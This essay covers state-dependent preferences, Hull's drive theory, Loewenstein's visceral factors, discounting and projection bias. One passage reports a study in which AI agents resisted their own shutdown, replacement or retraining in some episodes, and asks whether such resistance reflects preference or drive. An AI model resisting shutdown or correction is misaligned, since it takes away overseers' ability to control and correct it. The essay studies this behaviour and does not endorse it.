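# Visceral factors and state-dependent preferences as alternatives to drive models of behaviour

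## Drives, tastes and state-dependent preferences

State-dependent preferences are preferences that change systematically with the agent's condition. Most people will pay more for a sandwich before lunch than after it, and more for a painkiller when they have a headache. Economists represent such changes in the agent's utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. An older tradition in psychology treats hunger, thirst, fear and craving as drives, which are internal conditions, set off by a deficit or a cue, that push an agent towards one kind of behaviour. Both traditions try to explain why a hungry agent acts differently from a sated one. In the economic account, hunger changes how the agent compares outcomes, whereas in the drive account it produces eating without any comparison.

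### Preference, utility and choice

A preference is an agent's comparison between alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the basic form as "Agent A prefers X to Y", which distinguishes a preference from merely liking X and from the claim that X really is better. A taste is a fairly stable disposition to value some goods over others. Tastes influence preferences, but someone with a lasting fondness for barbecued chicken may still refuse it after a large meal.

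If a person can compare any two options in a finite set, and the comparisons never run in a circle, then one can give every option a number so that the preferred option always has the higher one. This assignment of numbers is a utility function. In this simplest version the numbers record only the order of the options, so 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 2 and 300. Nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Modern theorists start from preferences and construct the numbers from them, so an agent who "maximises utility" need not be pursuing pleasure or calculating anything.

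Take a person who will give up at most 2 units of money for a meal when sated, and at most 10 when hungry. Writing x for what the person ends up with and s for the person's state, a state-dependent utility function u(x, s) has one line for each state:

u(x, sated) = 2 × meals + money

u(x, hungry) = 10 × meals + money

Schilbach (2020), in *Psychology and Economics*, a lecture course at MIT, uses a function of the same shape, in which a burger is worth 5 dollars to a hungry person and 1 dollar to a full one. Schilbach also reports a study in which the prices people named changed with their state. Thirteen people recovering from heroin addiction named a price for an extra dose of the substitute drug buprenorphine later that day. The median was 50 dollars just after a scheduled dose and 75 dollars two hours before the next one. Schilbach warns that the sample is very small.

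People often have to choose before they know how things will turn out, so the theory needs probabilities. For example, a person might decide in the morning whether to order an evening meal at a fixed price p, payable on delivery, with an even chance of being hungry by then. The meal is worth 10 to the person if hungry and 2 if not, so the gain from ordering is either 10 − p or 2 − p. Expected utility is the sum of these gains, each weighted by its probability of one half. It equals 6 − p, so the order is worth placing at any price below 6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent acts as if maximising expected utility whenever the agent's preferences over gambles meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Any two gambles can be compared, preferences do not run in circles, a small enough chance of a bad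 outcome never rules out a gamble by itself, and whatever two gambles have in common does not affect which is better. The utility numbers now show more than the order of preferences, because the sizes of the gaps between them matter, and only their zero point and unit remain arbitrary.

An observer can see a person's choices but not their utility function. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to anything mental, and revealed preference theory grew from that proposal. Its central test, the weak axiom, is that someone who picks X when Y is available should not pick Y on another occasion when X is available. The person in the example fails this test by paying 7 for a meal at noon, when hungry, and keeping the 7 at two o'clock, after eating. The failure disappears if the observer records the person's state along with the choice,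 because each line of the function is consistent on its own.

An observer who may invent a new state for every preference reversal can explain any behaviour, so the state needs some measure apart from the choice it explains, such as hours since the last meal. Even then, some cases are awkward. Schilbach cites the Minnesota starvation experiment of 1944–45, in which hungry men spent money they could barely spare on old books, second-hand clothes and knickknacks, and afterwards could not say why. A taste for junk can be added to the preferences listed for the hungry state, but nothing about hunger would have led anyone to predict it.

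### Two meanings of "state"

Decision theorists used the word "state" in another sense before it was applied to hunger. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, a state is a way the world might turn out that the agent is uncertain about and cannot control. For example, rain and no rain are states, while a dry walk and a wet one are outcomes. Calling these states "states of nature" and conditions such as hunger or calm "internal states" helps keep the two senses apart.

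In the morning, a person treats hunger that evening as an uncertain event, like rain, and assigns it a probability of one half. By evening, the same hunger is the condition in which they choose. This double role conflicts with one of Savage's axioms, state neutrality, which requires the ranking of two outcomes to stay the same whichever state is actual. When hungry, the person would rather buy a meal for 7 than keep the money, but when not hungry, they would rather keep the money. Savage needed the axiom to infer an agent's beliefs from their bets.

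The usual remedy is to include the state in the description of the outcome, so that "a meal eaten hungry" and "a meal eaten sated" are different outcomes, each with a fixed value. But Savage's framework requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including impossible ones, such as a wet walk on a dry day or a meal eaten hungry when the agent is sated.

### Drive models

In a drive model, active drives produce behaviour directly, without one ranking of outcomes that holds across conditions. The psychologist Clark Hull published the best-known version in 1943. Deprivation, on Hull's account as *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* summarises it, puts the organism into an unpleasant condition, the drive, which raises its general level of excitation. Sooner or later some response relieves the condition. The relief strengthens the link between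 that response and the stimulus that came before it, and when the need returns the response is more likely. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* gives the rule in symbols, which in words come to this:

habit strength × drive = tendency to respond

Hull's product of drive and habit strength has no term for the value of food. In his theory, a rat eats because eating has relieved its hunger in the past and it is hungry now. A general drive also multiplies any two habits by the same factor, so it cannot by itself change which is stronger. Hull therefore treated the distinct sensations of hunger and thirst as stimuli to which different habits could attach.

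Drive reduction theory lost support from the 1960s, for reasons the neuroscientist Kent Berridge (2018) describes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. Experimenters put electrodes into the hypothalamus of rats and found sites where stimulation made the animals start eating, drinking or mating. The rats worked to switch the current on, although they should have worked to switch it off if drives are unpleasant. Dogs that received their full daily calories through a vein went on eating their usual meals and became obese. Hungry rats ran to a place where they could drink milk, but only walked to one where milk went straight into the stomach. Berridge concludes that hunger mainly raises the value of food and of the cues that predict it.

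These results are strong evidence against relief as the source of reward, but weaker evidence against drive models in the wider sense. Berridge's work separates "wanting", a pull towards a reward that a cue can trigger, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it, and shows that brain stimulation can increase wanting without increasing liking. An animal that works harder for something it enjoys no more than before may still rank outcomes, but its pleasure is a poor guide to that ranking.

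### Three positions

A hungry agent can be described in several ways that fall between Hull's product and the two-line utility function. Three of them differ enough in their consequences to be worth distinguishing.

On the *single-scale* position, a drive is one more input to a single utility function that compares outcomes across states. Both lines of the meal example are on the same scale, so a meal tonight, when hungry, can be compared with two meals tomorrow, when sated, and is worth more (10 against 4). In *Out of Control*, the economist George Loewenstein (1996) proposed a function of this kind for hunger, pain, craving, emotion and similar states, which he called visceral factors. The position fits the fact that people plan across states, for example by packing food for a long journey straight after breakfast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences adds that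 bodily changes such as a fall in blood sugar go along with changes in behaviour that people can often resist, which is easier to understand if hunger is weighed against other considerations than if it simply forces people to act. Loewenstein wrote that one can treat hunger as a mere input to tastes, but that doing so hides real differences between them. Hunger comes and goes within hours and is unpleasant even when what one eats stays the same, whereas whether a person would be better off with different tastes is a question for philosophers.

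The *separate-rankings* position keeps a ranking for each state and denies that the rankings can be compared. Its main support comes from multiplying the hungry line by three, which gives 30 × meals + 3 × money. The hungry person still pays at most 10 for a meal, and every other choice made while hungry is unchanged. But the expected gain from the morning order becomes 16 − 2p, so the person should accept any price below 8, rather than below 6 as under the original function. Choices made within each state are the same under both functions, so they cannot be used to choose between them. That would require an exchange rate between hungry and sated units, and the position holds that nothing fixes one.

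Economists face the same difficulty when they compare different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives the example of two people who rank three holidays, and gambles over them, identically, although the holidays range from living hell to a dream come true for one person and from bad to quite bad for the other. Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, have regarded a person as a succession of overlapping selves, and on that view comparing the hungry self with the sated self raises much the same problem. Doctors can face this problem in practice. Many women decide before childbirth to do without anaesthesia, ask for it once in pain, and regret it afterwards. Schilbach asks whether the doctor is obliged to obey the earlier self or the one in pain.

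A person with separate rankings can also lose money in a way that a far-sighted person with a single scale would not. Suppose that at two o'clock, when sated, they hold a voucher for a meal that evening. They value it at 2, so they sell it for 3. That evening, when hungry, they value it at 10, so they buy it back for 9. They now hold the same voucher and are 6 units poorer. Someone with a single scale who foresaw the hunger would have refused the 3. Such a loss is an imperfect test for separate rankings, though, because someone with a single scale who didn't foresee the hunger would also have sold.

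The *no-preference* position is limited to strong drive states, in which it holds that preference does not govern behaviour at all. Loewenstein's example is sleepiness. A slightly tired person weighs an early night against an evening out, and a very tired one may need to put the alarm clock across the room. Beyond that point, people no longer choose whether to sleep: "No one decides to fall asleep at the wheel, but many people do." He thought decision theory best suited to weak drive states and the drive mechanisms of Freudian and behaviourist psychology to strong ones, though he aimed to bring both kinds of state within decision theory.

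Anyone who equates preference with choice will find this position hard even to state, because whatever the driver does then counts as the driver's choice. It can be tested by asking whether consequences change behaviour. A heavy fine for dozing gives a tired driver a reason to stop for coffee while still alert. But if no fine, however large, has any effect once the driver's eyes are closing, then a ranking of outcomes does not explain what happens next. Many strong cravings differ because people who have them still respond to consequences. An addict who pays 75 dollars for a dose but would not pay 500, for example, is responding to price.

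### What the choice of description predicts

The descriptions can often be made to agree about behaviour already on record, but they make different predictions about situations the agent has not met before. Berridge describes an experiment in which rats learned that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of intensely salty water into the mouth. They hated the water and shrank from the lever. Overnight, the experimenters used drugs to put the rats into a state of sodium depletion, which none of them had ever experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, though they had not tasted the salt again.

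Hull's product of drive and habit makes the wrong prediction here. The rats' only habit towards the lever was to retreat from it, so a stronger drive should have made them retreat more vigorously. Adding an inborn attraction to salt would not explain the result, because the lever was only metal. The result follows if the value of salt depends on the body's state and transfers to whatever predicts salt. But this does not show that rats have a single scale for everything they want.

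Some AI agents act to preserve themselves in some situations but not in others. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had simulated users hand AI agents decisions about the agents' own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Across 15 models, the agents resisted in 26.4% of episodes, with rates for individual models ranging from 4% to 64%. They blocked the outcome half as often when they faced restriction instead of deletion. The researchers define self-preservation by what an agent does and make no claim about its intent. Whether such agents have preferences depends partly on what a preference is. Philosophers who regard preferences as states of mind tend to deny that machines have them, while functionalists, who identify preferences by their role in producing behaviour, can accept that they do.

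Forecasts are possible before that dispute is settled. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, contrasts people who expect powerful AIs to pursue reward for its own sake with people who expect training to leave a mixture of context-dependent patterns. The second view is closer to a drive model. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the difference matters because AIs that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on their motivations.

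If an agent resists shutdown because it prefers a finished task to an unfinished one, we would expect it to stop resisting once somebody else can finish the task, and perhaps to take precautions against shutdown before anyone has mentioned it. If talk of deletion instead triggers a drive to resist, we would expect the agent to resist wherever such talk appears, even where resistance gains it nothing, but not to resist an equally final shutdown that nobody described in those words.

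## Loewenstein's theory of visceral factors

People often act against their own interest and know it at the time. Charlie T, a former heroin addict whose case Loewenstein takes from a book on addiction, had been off the drug for a long time when a craving sent him rushing out of the house to find some, though he knew it would be a disaster for him. Anyone who infers preferences from choices has to conclude that Charlie preferred heroin, and cannot account for his own judgement that he was making a mistake. *Out of Control* tries to represent both the choice and the judgement in the mathematics of utility.

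### What makes a factor visceral

A visceral factor is a state that feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and changes how much a person wants some goods and activities compared with others. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive. Anger is unpleasant and increases the desire for aggression. Exhaustion feels bad and makes any further effort less appealing.

Loewenstein distinguishes visceral factors from tastes, which also affect what people want, in four ways. Visceral factors change faster than tastes, and they affect well-being even when consumption stays the same. They also vary with circumstances, such as deprivation or a smell, without changing lasting dispositions, whereas tastes change through slow experience and reflection, usually unexpectedly, and the change lasts. Finally, the two depend on different processes in the brain. Visceral factors reflect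 the chemical regulation of the body, while tastes are information in memory about how desirable things are.

The evidence that visceral factors and tastes work differently in the brain is weak. The main evidence is that one drug, the antidepressant fluoxetine, seems to moderate overeating, compulsive shopping, phobias and drug addiction. This may mean that visceral factors share a brain chemistry, but it does not show that tastes lack it.

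### Utility with hunger in it

To represent visceral factors, Loewenstein adds a new set of variables to the utility function:

U = Σₜ u(xₜ₁, …, xₜₙ, aₜ₁, …, aₜₘ, t)

Here xₜ₁ to xₜₙ are the amounts of n goods that the person consumes at time t, and aₜ₁ to aₜₘ are the levels of m visceral factors at that time. The function u gives the value of each moment, and U is the sum of these values. Experimenters might measure the level of hunger by the number of hours without food.

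Adding up moments in this way assumes that Monday's hunger has no effect on the value of Tuesday's dinner. A simpler version of the function assumes more:

U = Σₜ u(v₁(xₜ₁, aₜ₁, t), …, vₙ(xₜₙ, aₜₙ, t))

Each good now has its own value function v, which depends on the amount, the delay and at most one visceral factor. For example, v₁ might be the value of a meal given the person's hunger and v₂ the value of sleep given their tiredness, while u weighs meals against sleep. Economists call such a function separable. If a hungry person prefers soup to salad, separability requires that they still prefer soup when they are frightened or have a headache. The assumption lets an experimenter study hunger and food in isolation, but it rules out some of the paper's own examples, which only the general version allows. Loewenstein says that hunger affects the desire for sex, and that pain makes food as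 well as painkillers more attractive.

More food raises v and delay lowers it, but hunger can raise or lower it because it makes a good meal better and the lack of one worse. The formula for the hungry person in the earlier meal example, 10 × meals + money, leaves out the discomfort of going without food. Subtracting 4 would include it. The person would still pay at most 10 for a meal, and no other choice between goods made while hungry would change. But with no food in prospect, they would now pay up to 4 for a pill that took the hunger away. An observer therefore has to look at choices about which state to be in to find out whether a factor feels bad in itself.

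### The seven propositions

Loewenstein admits that hunger's effect on the desire for food is hardly surprising. His theory consists of seven propositions, so called to mark them as tentative, about how strong such effects are and how well people foresee them. They require two values for every good. The actual value, v, is the one a person's behaviour implies, and the desired value, vᵈ, is the one the person regards as being in their own interest.

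1. The stronger a visceral factor is now, the further the actual value of the good it concerns departs from the desired value.
2. When the factor lies in the future, the value that people plan to put on the good stays close to the desired value.
3. If a factor grows stronger both now and later, having the good now gains in actual value compared with having it later.
4. What people feel now slightly affects their decisions for later, even if the feeling will have gone by then.
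5. People underestimate how much visceral factors will affect their own behaviour.
6. People gradually forget how much such factors affected them, so that their past behaviour comes to puzzle them.
7. The same patterns hold between people, with another person taking the place of one's own past or future self.

In the formal versions, let a be a moderate level of hunger and a′ a higher one, both above the level at which going without food is no hardship. Let x and x′ be two amounts of food, and let a 0 in third place mean "now". Proposition 1 then reads:

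if vᵈ(x′, a′, 0) = vᵈ(x, a, 0), then v(x′, a′, 0) > v(x, a, 0)

Suppose x is a full lunch for someone mildly hungry, and x′ is a sandwich for the same person when ravenous. On reflection the person thinks each is worth 6, so the desired values are equal. The actual values are what the person would pay, 7 for the lunch and 11 for the sandwich. If each costs 9, the person will turn down the lunch, in line with their own judgement, but buy the sandwich against it.

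Proposition 2 concerns a future time t:

if vᵈ(x′, a′, t) = vᵈ(x, a, t), then v(x′, a′, t) ≈ v(x, a, t)

Ignoring ordinary discounting, the person a day in advance values the lunch and the sandwich at about 6 each, and would refuse to order either at a price of 9. Even if they foresee exactly how hungry they will be, they buy the sandwich when the time comes.

Proposition 3 does without desired value:

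if v(x, a, 0) = v(x′, a, t), then v(x, a′, 0) > v(x′, a′, t)

Someone who is mildly hungry now, and will be again this evening, may be indifferent between a snack now and a full meal this evening. If they are ravenous at both times, they take the snack. This proposition is easier to test because all its terms concern behaviour.

The sandwich example measures value in money, which works only if money is worth as much to a ravenous person as to a mildly hungry one. Separability guarantees this because it means that hunger changes only the value of food. Without it, a price of 11 might mean only that ravenous people care less about money.

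Giving future discomfort too little weight and failing to predict its effects have opposite consequences. Someone who cares little about tomorrow morning's misery will readily put the alarm clock across the room, while someone who doesn't foresee switching it off and going back to sleep sees no need to. Loewenstein finds both mistakes in addiction. Alcoholics take Antabuse, a drug that makes drinking agonising, when future agony seems unreal to them. Curious people try addictive drugs because they underestimate how craving will affect them and expect to be able to stop. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy had argued that addicts start with a realistic view of the consequences. Loewenstein objects that such addicts would save money by buying in bulk, which real addicts don't do. His later chapter *A Visceral Account of Addiction* (1999) treats addiction as an extreme case of a wide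 range of behaviour that visceral factors influence or control. A formal model of the misprediction came after that chapter.

The remaining propositions have more uneven support. People who shop when hungry buy too many groceries, which is the standard example of present feelings affecting decisions about the future. Neither version of the utility function can express this, because the value of tomorrow's food would have to depend on today's hunger, so Loewenstein adds another variable. As evidence that people forget such feelings, he cites a survey in which Stephen Morley asked people to recall a painful event. Of the participants, 59% could remember something of how the pain had felt, 41% could remember nothing of it, and none felt it again. Pain is therefore unlike a tune, which people can run through in their heads. But the evidence on how accurately people remember the intensity of pain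 is mixed, and about half of the childbirth studies that Loewenstein reviews found accurate recall.

### Three kinds of narrowing

As a visceral factor grows stronger, it narrows a person's concerns towards the good that would relieve it, towards the present and towards the self.

Cocaine addicts report that during a binge, food, sleep, money and the people they love all stop mattering. The amount of cocaine needed to compensate them for losing a given amount of anything else falls almost to zero. A separable utility function can produce this change only by raising the value of cocaine, because in such a function craving does not affect the value of money or sleep. The addicts, however, describe the value of everything else falling. Trades between cocaine and money reveal only the ratio of the two values, so they are consistent with either description.

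According to Loewenstein, hunger makes a person impatient only about food, and only when one of the options is available immediately. It should not affect choices between money now and money later, provided the money can't buy food, or choices between food tomorrow and food the day after.

A fasting experiment contradicts part of this. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, offered 50 people hypothetical choices between smaller amounts now and larger amounts later, once after eating and once after a ten-hour fast. They estimated the delay that would halve a reward's value. Fasting cut that delay from 35 days to 3 for chocolate bars, from about 90 to 40 for money, and from about 40 to 12 for song downloads. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, the effect on money and music was about a quarter of the effect on food. Hungry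 people might want money sooner to buy food, but that wouldn't explain the effect on song downloads.

The results look closer to the theory when real rewards are at stake. In *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, March, Ting and colleagues (2026) tested 70 people twice after an overnight fast, giving them a filling protein shake on one occasion. Hunger shifted their choices from healthy towards tasty food. It had no statistically significant effect on their patience for book coupons or on how they divided money between themselves and a charity. However, the estimated effects were nearly the same size in all three tasks (0.198, 0.188 and 0.175 in log odds), and only the food estimate was precise enough to be statistically significant, and only barely. The study is therefore weak evidence that hunger affects only food choices.

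Other findings are mixed. In *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, de Ridder, Kroese and colleagues (2014) found that hungry people were better able to appreciate large future rewards, though Skrynka and Vincent point out that the hungry group in that study was oddly patient about food as well. In *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022) compared 23 studies of people and animals deprived of food, water, sleep, money or drugs. The effects ranged from almost none for sleep to large for opioids, and food deprivation made no difference to pigeons. Downey and colleagues suggest that deprivation may change how much an outcome is worth without changing how people discount delay.

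Fasting experiments do not quite test the visceral theory's proposition about impatience, which requires hunger to rise both now and later. A fast raises hunger only now, and participants can expect to have eaten by the time a delayed chocolate bar arrives. An ordinary state-dependent utility function, with no excess weight on present feelings, already implies that a hungry person values chocolate now more than chocolate next week. Such a function can also explain an experiment that *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* describes, in which eating soup beforehand made people more patient about apple juice. The spillover to song downloads is harder to explain this way, but it also contradicts the claim that impatience is specific to the good.

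Loewenstein's claim that visceral factors narrow people's focus to themselves has held up least well, at least for mild hunger. He writes that people who are hungry, in pain or craving drugs tend to be selfish, and cites interrogators who use sleep deprivation and thirst to make prisoners betray their friends. *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies with a total of 795 people. In one, students outside a cafeteria divided 6 euros with a stranger. Those on their way in to lunch gave away 2.60 on average, and those on their way out gave 2.67. Dividing packs of nuts instead of money did not change the result. Across the pooled studies, hunger had a very small effect (about a tenth of a standard deviation) when the other person had no say, and no significant effect when the other person could respond. The hunger in these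 studies was much milder than the deprivation used in interrogations, so the findings don't test Loewenstein's claim in extreme cases.

The same researchers asked 197 other people to guess how much the hungry students had given, and the average guess was 1.96 euros. Proposition 7 implies that people underestimate the effect of visceral factors on others, but these participants overestimated it.

### Impulsiveness and discounting

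Economists usually explain impulsive behaviour by how people treat delay. Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that someone who does not discount the future at a constant rate will depart from their own plans. A common version, now called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, gives the present a special place:

U = u(x₀) + γδu(x₁) + γδ²u(x₂)

The factor δ is the ordinary discount for each period of delay. The factor γ, which is less than 1, applies once to any reward that is not immediate. If δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.6, a reward worth 6 in one period has a discounted value of 3.24, and a reward worth 8 in two periods has a discounted value of 3.89, so a person choosing between them plans to wait for the larger one. One period later, the smaller reward is available immediately and counts for its full 6, while the larger counts for only 4.32, so the person takes the smaller one.

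Hyperbolic discounting proper uses a smooth curve instead. In the form that Skrynka and Vincent fit to their data, the present value of a reward R after a delay D is

V = R / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. With k equal to 1 per day, and rewards of 6 and 8 a day apart, the person prefers the larger reward when both are far off and switches when the smaller one is two days away. The quasi-hyperbolic person switches only when the smaller reward is immediate.

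Hundreds of experiments with people and other animals support curves of this general shape. Loewenstein objects that they leave two things unexplained. People are much more impulsive about food, sex and drugs than about most other goods, even when the delay is the same. Circumstances other than delay also make people impulsive. For example, cookie shops vent the smell of baking into shopping malls. The smell changes neither the size of a cookie nor the time it takes to get one, so under either formula it should have no effect. A defender of discounting could reply that the smell makes the cookie itself worth more, but this reply accepts that a visceral factor is at work.

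On the visceral account, the smell of food affects behaviour by raising a, the level of appetite, as do the sight of food, its physical closeness and, perhaps most powerfully, a small taste. A short delay makes people impulsive only if the prospect of getting the good soon excites an appetite. It often does, as implied by the title *Pavlovian impatience: The anticipation of immediate rewards increases approach behaviour*. The two accounts therefore predict the same behaviour for many everyday temptations. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to hold the delay fixed and change what the person can see or smell.

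The psychologist Walter Mischel studied what makes it easier or harder for children to wait for a reward. Each child sat alone in a room and could ring a bell at any time to summon the experimenter, but would get the better of two prizes only by waiting until the experimenter came back. Children found waiting harder when either prize was in front of them, even if it was the better one. A photograph of the better prize helped them to wait. So did instructions to ignore the sweets or to think of chocolate bars as little brown logs.

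Loewenstein argues that discounting theories would predict more patience when the better prize is in view. Strictly, neither formula has a term for what the child can see, so both predict no difference, but that prediction is also wrong. His own explanation is that real sweets made the children hungrier and a photograph did not. This is plausible, though he cites no measurement of the rise in appetite. A drive model in which the sight of sweets simply triggers reaching for them would fit the main result equally well. It has more trouble explaining the effect of imagining the sweets as brown logs, because they look the same however the child thinks of them.

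Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women to make a non-binding decision in advance about anaesthesia in childbirth, and found that most reversed it once in labour. He attributed this to hyperbolic discounting. Loewenstein replies that, if so, at least some women should have changed their minds as labour approached, and none did. This objection works against the smooth hyperbolic curve, which allows a switch days ahead, but not against the quasi-hyperbolic formula that Loewenstein himself uses to represent discounting. Under that formula, nobody switches until relief is immediate.

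The women may also have reversed their decisions simply because they learned how much labour hurts. But Loewenstein points out that women who had given birth before did so too, and concludes that experience does little to help people appreciate future pain. Experience still seems to have some effect. *Exploring Women's Preferences for Labor Epidural Analgesia*, a survey of women at prenatal classes, found that those who had already had more children had a stronger preference for an epidural. Their preferences did not predict who went on to have one, although earlier research had found that such preferences did.

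### Is it still a utility model?

Some of Loewenstein's evidence seems to belong outside decision theory. His most striking case, taken from the neuroscientist Karl Pribram, is a woman who had gained more than a hundred pounds since brain surgery. At lunchtime, she told examiners that she wasn't hungry and didn't want steak. She said yes to chocolate, but didn't pursue it when none appeared. A few minutes later she saw other patients eating, pushed them aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. Back in the examining room she gave the same answers, even when the examiners reminded her of what she had just done.

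Loewenstein uses the case to show that visceral factors can influence behaviour without conscious thought. It looks much like a drive model, since the sight of food set off eating. But it fits his own theory poorly, because visceral factors are felt by definition and the woman reported feeling nothing. Either her reports were wrong or no visceral factor was involved. A single patient with brain damage is also weak evidence about ordinary hunger.

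The psychiatrist George Ainslie disputes the general idea that cues push people into action. Psychologists once thought that conditioning could govern behaviour directly, so that the clink of ice in a glass might set off drinking. Ainslie interprets later research as showing that a cue produces only an expectation. He adds that nobody has worked out whether appetites and emotions are part of such expectations or separate responses with motives of their own. If cues work only through expectations, even quick and thoughtless eating could still involve comparing outcomes.

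The two-value model is most useful between calm cases, where actual and desired value nearly coincide, and extreme ones, where people no longer feel they are deciding anything. Loewenstein thinks people call their own behaviour irrational mainly in this middle range, where they watch themselves act against their interest and say afterwards that they can't explain why. He contrasts this everyday use of the word with the technical definition of irrationality as breaking an axiom of choice. A dieter who eats cake need not have broken any axiom at that moment.

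This is still a utility model at any one moment. The ravenous person acts on v, compares options and responds to price. They pay 9 for the sandwich and would refuse to pay 12. Over two days, however, it is not a utility model, or at least not one with a single utility function. A sandwich eaten when ravenous on Tuesday is worth 6 on Monday and 11 on Tuesday, although neither the sandwich nor the expected hunger has changed. A single-scale function can value a sandwich eaten hungry differently from one eaten sated, but it must give each the same value on both days, apart from ordinary discounting. The general equation meets that requirement if it depends on t only through such discounting, but the first two propositions violate it.

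The mathematics also leaves open how to interpret the gap between the two values. The 11 could be what the sandwich is really worth to the person at that moment. It could also be a judgement of 6 plus a push of 5, in which case the model contains a drive, expressed in units of utility. Later models with two systems make this division explicit. The first reading implies that a driver who falls asleep at the wheel valued a few seconds of sleep more than staying alive. A large enough number can always be made to fit what happened, but it doesn't explain why the driver fell asleep. This is presumably why Loewenstein thinks drive theory gives the better account of such extreme cases.

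Several economists had proposed models in which a far-sighted self and a short-sighted self compete for control. Loewenstein points out that far-sighted selves work together, for example by putting the alarm clock out of reach every night, but short-sighted selves never do. People who sleep in do not disable the clock to help the next morning's sleepy self. In his view, the short-sighted "self" is not a second agent with plans but only the effect of a visceral factor, and the far-sighted self represents the person's tastes with visceral factors left out as far as possible.

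The paper gives reasons to doubt that desired value is a reliable standard. The formal version of proposition 2 treats plans made in advance as matching what people think is good for them. Yet Loewenstein also says that people give future pain too little weight, and calls the pregnant women rather cavalier about their own. If so, their calm judgement was mistaken, and what they asked for in labour may have been closer to their interest. Charlie T is an easier case because he thought heroin was a disaster even while he was looking for it.

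## Hot-cold empathy gaps and projection bias

Someone who plans a summer holiday in midwinter may choose a place that turns out to be too hot. They know that heat will appeal to them less in July, but underestimate how much less. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) give this example in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*. Projection bias is the tendency to predict that future tastes will be closer to present tastes than they turn out to be. When a visceral factor causes the change in tastes, the mistake is a hot-cold empathy gap. A hot state is one with a strong visceral factor active, such as hunger or craving, and a cold state is one without. The gap is a failure in one state to predict or understand behaviour in the other. Loewenstein's earlier propositions about prediction and memory described such mistakes in general terms, and the 2003 model quantifies them.

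### The model

Let u(c, s) be the true value of consuming c in state s. A person who is now in state s′ predicts this value to be

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′)

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the bias. (It is unrelated to a, the level of a visceral factor.) Someone with α = 0 correctly predicts what they will want, while someone with α = 1 expects to want exactly what they want now.

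Suppose a snack is worth 10 to a person when hungry and 2 when sated, and that α = 0.5. After lunch, the person predicts that a snack late that afternoon, when they will be hungry, will be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If a colleague offers to bring one for 8, they decline, then regret it once they are hungry. A hungry person choosing for a time when they will be sated also predicts 6, so they would pay 5 for a snack that will be worth 2 to them.

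The formula combines two claims. The first, state dependence, is that tastes change with a person's state, so a snack is worth more to someone who is hungry. The second, misprediction, is that people misjudge the size of this change, so α is greater than 0. People can have state-dependent tastes and still predict them correctly, as when someone packs the right amount of food for a journey straight after breakfast. But this kind of misprediction requires state dependence, because if hunger did not affect the value of a snack, the two terms in the formula would be equal and the prediction would be right whatever the value of α.

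An experiment in which hungry people choose more food than sated people supports only the claim that preferences depend on people's current state. To show that people mispredict their future preferences, researchers have to vary the state in which people choose the good while holding constant the state in which they will consume it.

Projection bias has no effect on choices about what to consume immediately, because the person is already in the relevant state. By contrast, in Loewenstein's 1996 theory a ravenous person can buy a sandwich against their own judgement. Someone with projection bias always acts on their judgement at the time, but that judgement is wrong. Projection bias therefore doesn't explain why Charlie T went looking for heroin against his own judgement, though it might explain why he first tried it.

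The formula also requires a single scale for hungry and sated utility, because it averages the two. In the earlier meal example, multiplying the hungry line by three left every choice within a state unchanged, but it changes what a person with projection bias predicts. With the original lines (10 × meals + money when hungry, 2 × meals + money when sated), a sated person with α = 0.5 predicts that they will pay up to 6 for a meal when hungry. With the hungry line tripled, the average becomes 16 × meals + 2 × money, and the predicted price rises to 8. A predicted price of 6 implies α = 0.5 with the original hungry line and α = 0.75 with the tripled one. Someone who thinks that hungry and sated utilities cannot be compared can still accept that people mispredict their choices, but not that α measures the size of the error.

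When planning over several periods, people in the model choose the plan with the highest total predicted utility. Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people foresee which states they will be in and misjudge only how those states will change their tastes. The true preferences are time-consistent, so someone who predicted them correctly would make one plan and keep to it. A person with projection bias may abandon a plan because their tastes change more than they expected.

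In an earlier version of the paper, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) show that even when people mispredict their preferences, they keep to their plans if the difference in value between any two options is the same in every state. They give the example of a student who takes up smoking and means to stop when she graduates. If she underestimates only the harm to her health, she will be worse off than she expected but will still stop. If she underestimates how much she will crave cigarettes, she may carry on smoking.

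The model's simplicity makes it less realistic. In the model, a person is as bad at predicting thirst as at predicting cocaine addiction, and hungry people are as bad at imagining being full as full people are at imagining hunger. They also never notice their mistake, although the advice not to shop on an empty stomach suggests that real people sometimes do.

### Habits and addiction

The authors apply the model to habits, where the state depends on what the person has consumed in the past. They assume that enjoyment depends on how far consumption exceeds what the person is used to:

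u(c, s) = v(c − s)

Here s is the person's habit, and v rises with consumption, but each extra unit adds less. High spending today raises tomorrow's habit, which makes any given amount less enjoyable tomorrow and makes each extra unit add more enjoyment. Both effects are reasons to start low and increase spending over time.

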